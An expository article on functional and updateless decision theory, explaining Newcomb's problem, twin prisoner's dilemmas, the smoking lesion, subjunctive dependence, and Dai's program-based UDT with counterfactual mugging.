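# When two processes count as one decision in functional and updateless decision theory

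## Newcomb's problem, twins and the question of what counts as one decision

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice for agents whose decisions other processes may copy, simulate or predict. An agent's decision function is the mathematical function that her reasoning computes, which takes her information and goals and returns an action. According to FDT, she should choose the output of this function that has the best results, counting the results everywhere the function is computed. According to UDT, she should follow the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account, where a policy is a complete map from possible inputs to actions. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) trace UDT, the older theory, to Dai's work of 2009 and present FDT as a generalisation of it.

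Functional and updateless decision theory both rest on the idea that an agent's decision can settle what another process does, even when no signal passes between them. For example, if an agent cooperates, an exact copy of her in an identical situation will cooperate too. Both theories advise her to choose for all such processes at once, but this advice is of little use if she cannot tell which processes those are. Writers on the two theories have proposed several rules for identifying them. The need for a rule arises from an older dispute over thought experiments in which an act is correlated with something it does not cause.

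That dispute concerns expected utility, the standard measure of how good an option is. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely. The probabilities must therefore vary with the option. The dispute is over whether they should vary only where the act has an influence, or also where the act is merely evidence about the state of the world.

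Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility when the act itself is treated as evidence. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the two camps can share a single formula for expected utility. They differ over which background states an agent may treat as independent of her act. CDT requires only that the act have no causal influence on those states, while EDT also requires that it carry no information about them.

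### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two views disagree, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in B; otherwise B is empty. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what B contains.

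| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent asks how probable a full box is, given each of her options. Given one-boxing the probability is 0.99, and given two-boxing it is 0.01. Her values are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

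She takes one box. A CDT agent takes both, because she uses the same probability *p* that B is full whichever option she is considering. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*.

A diagram shows where the two calculations diverge. Each node is a variable in the problem, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first causally influences the second.

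```
Predisposition ───> Act ─────────────────> Money
      │                                      ^
      └───────────> Prediction ───> Box B ───┘
```

"Predisposition" stands for the earlier state of the agent's mind, which shaped both her act and the prediction. The CDT agent evaluates one-boxing with the *do* operation, which Judea Pearl formalised. The operation *do*(Act = one-box) sets the node Act to one-boxing and recomputes every node that can be reached by following arrows out of Act, which here is only Money. Predisposition, Prediction and Box B keep their probabilities, as though there were no arrow from Predisposition to Act. Setting a node in this way is called an intervention, and an agent's decision node is the one she imagines setting to different values when she compares her options.

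The EDT agent makes no such cut. She treats her act as evidence about the predisposition that produced it, and therefore about the forecast and the contents of the box. Her probability of a full box is therefore 0.99 when she evaluates one-boxing and 0.01 when she evaluates two-boxing.

One-boxers point out that almost everyone who took one box left with a million, while almost everyone who took both left with a thousand. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a reply for two-boxers. Suppose the agent has a friend who has seen inside B and wants her to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether B is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without hearing it. As for the wealth of one-boxers, people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make them rich.

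Robert Stalnaker put the point in terms of bets, in a letter to David Lewis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places near the start of causal decision theory (CDT). Stalnaker (1980) wrote that an agent who takes both boxes should bet that she will not get the million, and that if she had taken one box, she should have bet that she would. She has no reason for regret, since a different choice would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Defenders of CDT can agree that it is wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake. Philosophers have disagreed about the case for more than fifty years, largely over whether an agent who imagines choosing otherwise should imagine the contents of box B staying the same.

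### The twin in the other room

The psychological twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second agent. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

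A CDT agent treats the twin's choice as a background state, like the contents of box B. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability that the twin cooperates, so two CDT agents both defect and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent who is certain that her twin will match her compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with the CDT agent and calls cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin cooperates but has no effect on the twin's choice.

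The two views can conflict even when the match is imperfect. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes prisoners who serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose a prisoner thinks it 80% likely that her partner will choose as she does. Given that she confesses, she expects to serve 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. Given that she stays silent, she expects to serve 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. On EDT she should therefore stay silent, but on CDT she should confess, because confessing cuts her sentence from eight years to five if her partner confesses and from one year to none if her partner stays silent.

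### The smoking lesion

Most people's intuitions go the other way in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smokers often get a fatal lung cancer, but smoking does not cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them the cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Stern calls this kind of case Big Tobacco's Dream, after the tobacco industry's old hope that a gene would explain the link between smoking and cancer.

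If smoking is a reliable sign of the lesion, the EDT agent calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. The CDT agent reasons that her choice doesn't affect whether she has the lesion and that smoking is $1,000 better either way, so she smokes. Here the CDT agent looks sensible, while the EDT agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a condition she cannot change.

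The smoking lesion problem is a weaker test of EDT than it looks. According to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who has noticed her own craving gets no further evidence from smoking that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an EDT agent can escape the problem in this way. They add that if she lived among other EDT agents, none of them would smoke, and the correlation she fears would not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

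The diagram above is still useful for comparing a lesion with a predictor, because every arrow can stay where it is when Lesion replaces Predisposition, Cancer replaces Prediction and Survival replaces Box B. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must therefore treat the two cases alike. She may two-box and smoke, or one-box and refrain, but no consistent agent does what seems best in both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work, in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. One obliges her to one-box and takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast. The other forbids her to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first, which makes a full box much more likely, and refuse the second, which doesn't improve her chances of survival. The two cases must therefore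 differ in some way that matters to her.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this without changing their view, because a commitment made before the forecast causally influences it and a choice made afterward does not. The thought experiment therefore shows a difference between predictors and lesions, but it leaves open whether that difference should still matter after the prediction has been made.

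### Lewis's argument

Twins and predictors look like different things, and a theory might treat them differently. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that for the purposes of decision they are the same. He first redescribed the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's props. Each prisoner may take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. If a prisoner declines, the partner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Each prisoner's situation then has three features:

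1. I am offered a thousand, and may take it or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you do not take your thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, but its third is that the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will not take her thousand. Lewis removes this difference by dropping details that do not matter to the choice. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the agent cannot affect it. No one has to make a prediction, because a machine could run a process whose result could be used to predict the choice, and release the million according to that result.

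Lewis says the best process of that kind is simulation, which means making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. An atom-for-atom duplicate would do, and so might a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. Beads or marks would resemble the agent only through what he calls "some complicated isomorphism", a relabelling under which their workings correspond to hers. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner. This makes the third condition of the prisoner's dilemma a special case of Newcomb's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gibbard and Harper with making the same observation a year earlier.

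A fellow prisoner may be a poor replica, and Lewis calculates how reliable the replica must be for the two views to conflict. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The two views disagree whenever the agent's estimate of the replica's reliability, averaged over her two options, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, so the replica need only be slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The payoffs in the twin case give the same threshold. If the probability of a match is *c*, cooperating is worth *c* × $1,000,000 to an EDT agent and defecting is worth $1,001,000 − *c* × $1,000,000, so cooperating is worth more when *c* exceeds 0.5005.

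Lewis still rejected one-boxing. He would take the thousand in both cases, however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because taking it does not affect whether he gets the million. Leslie (1991) considered the same material and reached the opposite conclusion. He imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe. If he throws a stone, the double throws one too, so if he wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw his own stone in the right way. He calls this relation "quasi-causing". He grants that it is not true causation, but he thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

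### Which processes one choice settles

FDT and UDT support Leslie's view of the double. Nobody has an exact double, though, and most cases in the literature involve near-copies, simulations and forecasters. A CDT agent doesn't need to ask which of these count as making her decision, because she considers only what her act causes. An EDT agent doesn't need to either, because she can treat a twin who matches her 80% of the time as evidence that is 80% reliable. But a theory on which an agent chooses for several processes at once needs a criterion for which processes those are. Soares and Levinstein describe the twin as running "(a close approximation of)" the agent's algorithm, and they concede that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to later work.

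Even with the same rooms and payoffs, what the agent should do depends on whether the person in the other room counts as making her decision. If so, she is comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000 and should cooperate. If not, she should defect, because defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the other person does.

The online essay *Counterfactuals* puts the difficulty in terms of what an agent imagines. When a one-boxer imagines taking both boxes, she usually imagines the forecast changing to match. When a non-smoker imagines smoking, she does not imagine acquiring the lesion. Yet a lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, much as the state of a brain causes both the choice and the forecast. Something other than the pattern of causes has to justify the difference, and the natural candidate is that the predictor in some sense goes through the agent's own decision while the lesion does nothing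 of the kind. Writers have spelled out that sense in several ways:

- Same code: two processes make one decision if they run the same program on the same input.
- Same output: they make one decision if they are bound to return the same answer to the question at hand, as two sound calculators of different design return the same sum.
- Same input-output map: they make one decision if they would agree on every possible input, including the inputs that neither of them receives.
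- Correlation: they make one decision if learning what one of them does changes the probability of what the other does, for whatever reason.
- Same consequences: they make one decision if either could stand in for the other, everywhere that bears on the choice, without changing the expected utility of any option.

Newcomb's predictor is already an awkward case for this list. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to work from a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper, and they say that it does not literally implement the agent's decision function. So the predictor need not run her code, and if it errs one time in a hundred, it does not always return her output either. An agent who required identical code would have to treat the contents of box B as fixed and take both boxes, as CDT recommends. If correlation is enough, the predictor counts, but so do the lesion and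 a forecaster who looked only at the agent's genes or nationality.

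## Functional decision theory: every run of the same function is one node

In functional decision theory (FDT), two processes make one decision when they compute the same function, even if they run different programs on different machines and share no history. Yudkowsky (2010) developed the argument for this rule in *Timeless Decision Theory*, for an earlier theory of the same name. He began with a prediction problem, asking how an observer should represent two machines that are about to work out the same sum.

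### Two calculators and a missing node

A causal graph describes causes and also constrains probabilities. If neither of two events influences the other, then an observer who knows the state of everything upstream of both should learn nothing new about one event from seeing how the other turned out. The upstream facts "screen off" each event from the other.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with dice. An experimenter writes the same number, from one to six, on two slips and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. An assistant in each place rolls a die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two totals are correlated. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slip is at least 4, so the total on Neptune is at least 5. But an observer who has already read one of the slips learns nothing about the Neptunian total from the Mongolian one.

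He then puts a calculator in each place, set to multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at the same moment. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. The observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and is satisfied they work, but she has not done the multiplication. Someone she trusts has told her the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks both are equally likely.

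This time, inspecting the causes does not remove the correlation. The observer has seen everything physical that will determine the two displays, and she still expects them to match. On a standard reading of the causal graph, as *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* points out in an informal version of the argument, any uncertainty she has left about one display should be independent of her uncertainty about the other. That would give her the wrong probabilities:

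| What the displays show | If the displays are independent | What she should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
| They show different numbers | 50% | 0% |

Treating the displays as independent would cost her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the Mongolian display shows 669,186 and the Neptunian one shows 669,168. If the displays were independent, the ticket would be worth $25. Yudkowsky thinks she should not pay even ten cents for it.

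His remedy is to add a node for the result of the multiplication itself:

```
          ┌──> Calculator in Mongolia ──> Display in Mongolia
          │                                      ^
Factory ──┤                             Value of 678 × 987
          │                                      v
          └──> Calculator on Neptune ───> Display on Neptune
```

The observer can learn the new node's value only indirectly, from either display or her own calculator, and she then knows what both displays will show. Inspecting the two machines no longer makes the displays independent, because both still depend on the value of 678 × 987.

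Some statisticians would object that a product has only one value, so a claim about it cannot have a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky replies that people sometimes have to act on such questions. For example, someone might have to choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication would choose the first, treating the product much as she would treat a coin.

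The observer needs the node only because she cannot see every logical consequence of what she already knows. If she could, she would get the answer by inspecting the transistors. Yudkowsky therefore takes no position on whether computations exist outside the physical world. He claims only that, in an observer's reasoning, uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause.

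### From predicting to choosing

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, since the argument so far concerns only what an observer should expect. Yudkowsky says that a person may use such graphs for prediction without adopting his rule for choice. To get from prediction to that rule, he needs the agent to treat her own decision as a computation of the same kind.

His example is Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, see which boxes it takes, and use its choice to decide whether to fill box B. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. An observer who had inspected Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. would still not know what either choice would be, but she would expect them to match, as she did with the calculators. Her graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one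 arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

Suppose that Bob, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), has watched a thousand such games. He confidently expects box B to be full whenever he sees another player take one box, but on his own turn he treats his choice as unconnected with the copy's and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has replaced a graph that worked a thousand times only because he is now the player. He adds that Bob is imagining a world in which one computation gives two different answers, even though Bob has enough information to see that such a world is impossible.

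Yudkowsky gives the causal theorist a reply in which an outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the one-box button for Bob. Box B would be empty and Bob would leave with nothing. If this is what Bob one-boxing would mean, his reasoning involves no contradiction, because the computation returns "two-box" in both places and only his hand movement differs. The charge of inconsistency holds only if "choosing otherwise" means that Bob's reasoning reaches a different conclusion.

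Yudkowsky also concedes that agents who follow his theory imagine impossible worlds. A fixed computation on a fixed problem has only one output, so every option except the one the agent ends up taking is logically impossible. He says the agent does not yet know which options are impossible, whereas Bob can already tell that his imagined world is. This is a reason to prefer the theory's way of imagining alternatives, but it doesn't prove that the causal theorist has made a mistake.

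### Different programs, one node

Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its result depends on the numbers being multiplied. The product 678 × 987 is a computation, with fixed inputs and a single result. His nodes stand for computations, so two runs of the same algorithm share a node only if they have the same input.

Two programs can share a node even if they compute their output differently. According to a well-known story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss was told to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw at once that the answer was 5,050. A classmate who added them in order would have got the same answer more slowly. Similarly, a predictor might leave out every detail of Andy's mind that provably doesn't affect his choice. If the shortcut and the full computation provably return the same output, an observer must give both outputs the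 same probability, and Yudkowsky lets one node stand for both. This makes the "same output" rule precise, because a proof either exists or does not.

The rule doesn't cover a predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000, because no proof connects such a predictor's answer to Andy's. For this case Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. The arrow runs in that direction because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction wouldn't change Andy's behaviour. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes a rule from him that covers both cases, which is that an agent should treat her choice as settling every run of her computation and every run of any computation that depends on it.

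Yudkowsky calls his treatment of fallible predictors "somewhat ad-hoc". Part of the problem is that logical implication works differently from causation. If A causes B and B causes C, knowing A usually leaves some doubt about C, and learning B reduces that doubt. If A implies B and B implies C, knowing A already settles C. Causal graphs suit chains of causes, but Yudkowsky doubts that they suit chains of implications. He says he would have to scrap his solution if his arrow ever led an agent to take seriously a world she could see was inconsistent.

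### Subjunctive dependence

FDT keeps the node for an abstract result. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. More generally, a process subjunctively depends on a function if the process would have been different had the function's output been different.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use calculators as an example. If one calculator displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, a second calculator doing the same sum will almost certainly display 7336 as well. The match is not quite guaranteed, because a cosmic ray might upset a circuit in one of them. Such errors weaken the connection between the two machines without removing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of a predictor whose model of the agent is slightly wrong.

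Two calculators can give the same answer without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, but Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two on opposite sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. These would also agree. Two species might similarly arrive at the same theory of rational choice, and members of each would then have reason to expect members of the other to act as they do.

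Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe writes down whatever number a calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the display, and it also depends subjunctively on the result of the calculation, since she would have written a different number if that result had been different.

A coincidental match does not make two things one node. Suppose the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because neither colour depends on the other and no function determines both. Yudkowsky and Soares put the smoking lesion in the same category, because the process that causes the cancer does not compute whether the person will smoke.

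The test in the pink-calculator case is to imagine changing one thing and see whether the other changes with it. This is easy with a colour, because the scribe could have bought a green calculator. It is much harder with a function, because 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled anything but 7336. A conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible is called a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. The pink-calculator case therefore illustrates the distinction but doesn't provide a general method for drawing it.

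### Intervening on the type

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how FDT differs from CDT using the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. In the word "banana", the letter *a* is one type, and the three *a*'s on the page are its tokens. When a CDT agent considers her options, she imagines changing a token, her own act on this occasion. An FDT agent imagines changing the type, which is the output of her decision function wherever something computes it.

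In the twin prisoner's dilemma, when an FDT agent imagines cooperating, it imagines a different output for the function that both twins compute, so the other twin cooperates in that scenario too. Soares and Levinstein summarize the theory with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action" and say that copies move in "subjunctive lock-step".

FDT is still a theory of which act an agent should perform, not which decision function she should have. The agent compares the available acts by supposing, for each one, that her decision function had returned it.

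### The equation

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent following any of the rival theories builds a hypothetical world for each available act, calculates that world's expected value, and performs the act with the highest value. The theories differ in how the agent builds these hypothetical worlds.

FDT could use an operator called *true*, which would take a logical statement and adjust all the agent's probabilities to fit a world in which the statement held. An FDT agent could then evaluate one-boxing by applying *true* to the statement "my decision function returns one-box". A mathematician could use the same operator to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false.

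Nobody knows how to define *true*. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't work, because there is no accepted definition of conditioning on a false logical statement, and all but one of the statements about what the agent's function returns are false. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss two approaches, one based on graphs and the other on proof search.

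Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by borrowing the *do* operation from CDT. They give the FDT agent a graph that contains logical dependencies as well as causes, and she can then use *do* on a node that stands for the output of a function. The three theories become:

```
EDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | Obs = x, Act = a )
CDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )
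FDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) )
```

E is expected value, V is the value of the outcome, and *x* is what the agent has observed. P is her set of probabilities and G is her graph. The last line is equation (4) in the paper, which defines FDT. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, while a CDT agent intervenes on her act. An observation also changes which node the FDT agent intervenes on, whereas a CDT agent would use it to revise her probabilities.

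The quotation marks around FDT(P, G, *x*) show that it is the name of a variable in the agent's model. The name looks circular because it mentions P and G, which make up the model that contains the variable. The model might seem to need a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on forever.

Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows how to avoid the regress. The same technique is used in a "quine", a program that prints its own source code. A quine contains a template with a gap in it, and instructions for filling the gap with the template's own text, so it can produce a full description of itself without storing one. An agent's model can refer to itself in the same way.

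The agent also needs to name the output of her function before she knows what it is. She can do this just as we can write "the value of 678 × 987" before doing the multiplication. She represents the output as a variable, tries out different values for it, and acts on the one that gives the best result.

### Fiona's calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the equation to an agent called Fiona, who faces Newcomb's problem. In simplified form, her graph is:

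```
                      ┌──> Act ───────────────────────> Money
Output of Fiona's ────┤                                   ^
decision function     └──> Prediction ──> Box B ──────────┘
                               ^
                            Accuracy
```

"Accuracy" records whether the predictor gets this case right, which has a probability of 0.99. Fiona's decision function takes the place that the agent's predisposition had in the CDT agent's graph, and she intervenes there instead of on her act. Her calculation runs as follows:

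1. She sets the output of her function to "one-box". Act becomes one-boxing with certainty.
2. She follows the other arrow. The predictor now forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.99, so the probability that box B is full is also 0.99.
3. With these probabilities, one-boxing is worth $990,000.
4. She sets the output to "two-box". Act becomes two-boxing, and the probability that box B is full falls to 0.01.
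5. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000.
6. Her function returns the option with the higher value, so she takes one box.

Once Fiona has finished deliberating, she can be almost certain that she will one-box and 99% certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still has no reason to change her mind and take the extra thousand. She would have to compare her options again, and to imagine two-boxing she would again set her function's output to "two-box", in which case box B is probably empty. She reasons this way because she refuses to imagine her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same, not because she believes that her choice sends a signal into the past.

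Proponents of FDT say that a causal theorist who imagines two-boxing is like someone who watches a working calculator add 6288 and 1048 and imagines it displaying 3159 while the sum remains 7336. But a calculator could malfunction and display 3159, so imagining this is coherent. The comparison supports FDT only if we already accept that an agent considering another option should suppose that her reasoning worked properly and reached a different conclusion.

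### The same arithmetic with different arrows

Fiona gets the same figures as an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT). The two agents differ in the smoking lesion problem, where the EDT agent can reuse its earlier calculation with new labels. Fiona can't reuse her graph, because an arrow now runs from her decision function to her act but not to the cancer.

Because the lesion makes people love smoking, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an agent with the lesion has different goals from one without it, and therefore a different decision function. Fiona doesn't know which of the two she is running. If she imagines the lesion version returning "smoke", her act changes only if she has the lesion, and the probability that she has it, *p*, stays the same. The expected value of smoking is then *p* × $1,000 higher than that of not smoking, so she smokes.

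Under this treatment, whether two functions are the same depends on very fine detail. The name of Fiona's function includes her probabilities and her graph, and the probabilities include what she values. Two people who follow FDT therefore compute different functions if their beliefs or goals differ. Even exact twins in separate rooms might seem to compute different functions, since one is working out what is best for Mary and the other what is best for Norman. Yudkowsky discusses a pair like this in his earlier theory and counts their computations as the same once "I" replaces each name. That judgement is sensible, but it depends on first deciding which substitutions are allowed.

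The tickle defence lets an EDT agent escape the smoking lesion problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse.

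Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor never errs. An EDT agent takes paying as proof that the house is sound and refusing as proof that it is infested, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. Noticing her own motives doesn't help her, because it doesn't remove the correlation.

Fiona's graph has arrows leading from her decision function to the prediction and on to the letter, but none to the termites. Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If her function returns "pay", the letter comes only when the house is sound, and her expected loss is *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the letter comes only when the house is infested, and her expected loss is *p* × $1,000,000. Refusing saves her (1 − *p*) × $1,000 on average, so she refuses. Once the letter has arrived, her decision is perfectly correlated with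 both the prediction and the termites, but she treats only the prediction as depending on it, a distinction she couldn't make if she counted every correlation as dependence.

### The graph that FDT takes as given

In each of these cases, the equation gives a sensible answer because someone has already drawn the right arrows. Fiona's graph has to specify which functions get a node, which physical processes depend on each function and how reliably, and how one function's output bears on the outputs of others, because the equation does not. Fiona one-boxes because the first graph has an arrow from her function to the thing she cares about, and she smokes because the second graph has no such arrow. The graphs differ because one problem describes a predictor and the other describes a lesion.

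CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. A researcher can test whether a drug affects blood pressure by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others, but nobody can make 678 × 987 equal 669,168 and see which displays change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no comparable method exists for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a satisfactory answer.

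The gap matters most for processes that resemble the agent without duplicating her. Soares and Levinstein hold that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, its output should still vary with hers in her hypotheticals, but they leave to later work the account of similarity that would settle when this is so. In Newcomb's problem, they infer from the predictor's record that it must be running an algorithm very highly correlated with the agent's. But the lesion predicts cancer just as reliably as the predictor predicts the agent's choice, and nobody concludes that the lesion runs an algorithm. A good record is therefore not enough to justify an arrow, and one also needs to know how the predictor makes its forecasts.

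Even two exact copies share a node only if each computes one definite function. Whether they do is debatable in some cases, such as when one of two calculators displays every result with its sign reversed.

### Policies as mechanisms

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers another way to draw the node on which an FDT agent intervenes. A mechanised causal graph has two layers. The first contains ordinary variables, such as an act, a prediction and the contents of a box. The second contains a "mechanism" node for each variable, which determines how that variable responds to whatever influences it. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy.

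In the graph for Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to her act, and another path runs from her policy to the prediction, because the predictor based it on what sort of agent she is. A CDT agent still intervenes only on the act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the policy, which changes both the act and the prediction.

CDT and FDT can use the same graph and differ in where they intervene on it. The graph also makes part of FDT look less strange, because if the predictor studied the agent last week, her policy influenced the forecast through ordinary causation. The path from policy to forecast then needs no special node for a logical fact.

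The twins are harder to fit into the two-layer format. Neither twin's policy causes the other's, and if they grew up on opposite sides of the universe, their policies have no common cause either. To reproduce FDT's advice, whoever draws the graph must either connect the two policy nodes or replace them with one. The format doesn't determine whether a pair of agents should get one policy node or two.

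## Updateless decision theory: finding oneself inside a program of the world

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs a graph on which someone has already marked what depends on the agent's decision function. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent must find those connections itself. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) treats the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that may run the agent's program at one or more points. The agent inspects the world program and works out what would follow from each output it could return.

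Dai calls the agent's program S. It takes an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and observations, and returns an output. The agent asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of another output Z. Some consequences, which Dai calls computational, are easy to trace. If another program calls S as a subroutine with input X, that program will receive Y and continue from there.

Other consequences take more reasoning. Suppose a program calls S′ instead of S, where S′ is written differently but always returns the same output as S for the same input. The agent's choice of output for S then also determines what S′ returns. Dai calls these logical consequences, and they don't require S and S′ to match completely. S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs.

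An agent that follows UDT needs to know what each of its possible outputs implies about the things it cares about, so it doesn't have to sort processes into those that make its decision and those that don't. A process that reproduces one bit of the agent's output may affect the outcome even though it is hardly a second copy of the agent.

### From outputs to expected utility

The agent may not know which program the world is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways in which these programs could run. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how probable each combination of runs would be if S returned Y. It then weights the utilities by these probabilities and returns the output with the highest total:

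```
choose the Y that maximises  Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, ...) × U(E1, E2, E3, ...)
```

Here E1 is a complete run of P1, E2 is a complete run of P2, and P_Y is the agent's probability for a combination of runs if S returns Y. The agent needs probabilities because it cannot work out every logical consequence of its choice. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" subroutine supplies them. He leaves open both the design of this subroutine and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

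Dai illustrates the theory with a case called counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. In Dai's program for this case, the heads branch calls S and the tails branch calls a separate program, Omega_Predict.

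Let *p* be the probability that Omega_Predict returns "pay" if S pays, and *q* the probability that it returns "pay" if S refuses. The agent compares:

- paying: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + *p* × $10,000)
- refusing: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + *q* × $10,000)

Paying is better if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.01. The agent therefore has to judge whether its choice shifts the prediction by more than one percentage point, and can leave open whether Omega_Predict is a copy of S. The theory is updateless because both branches keep their weight after the agent sees heads.

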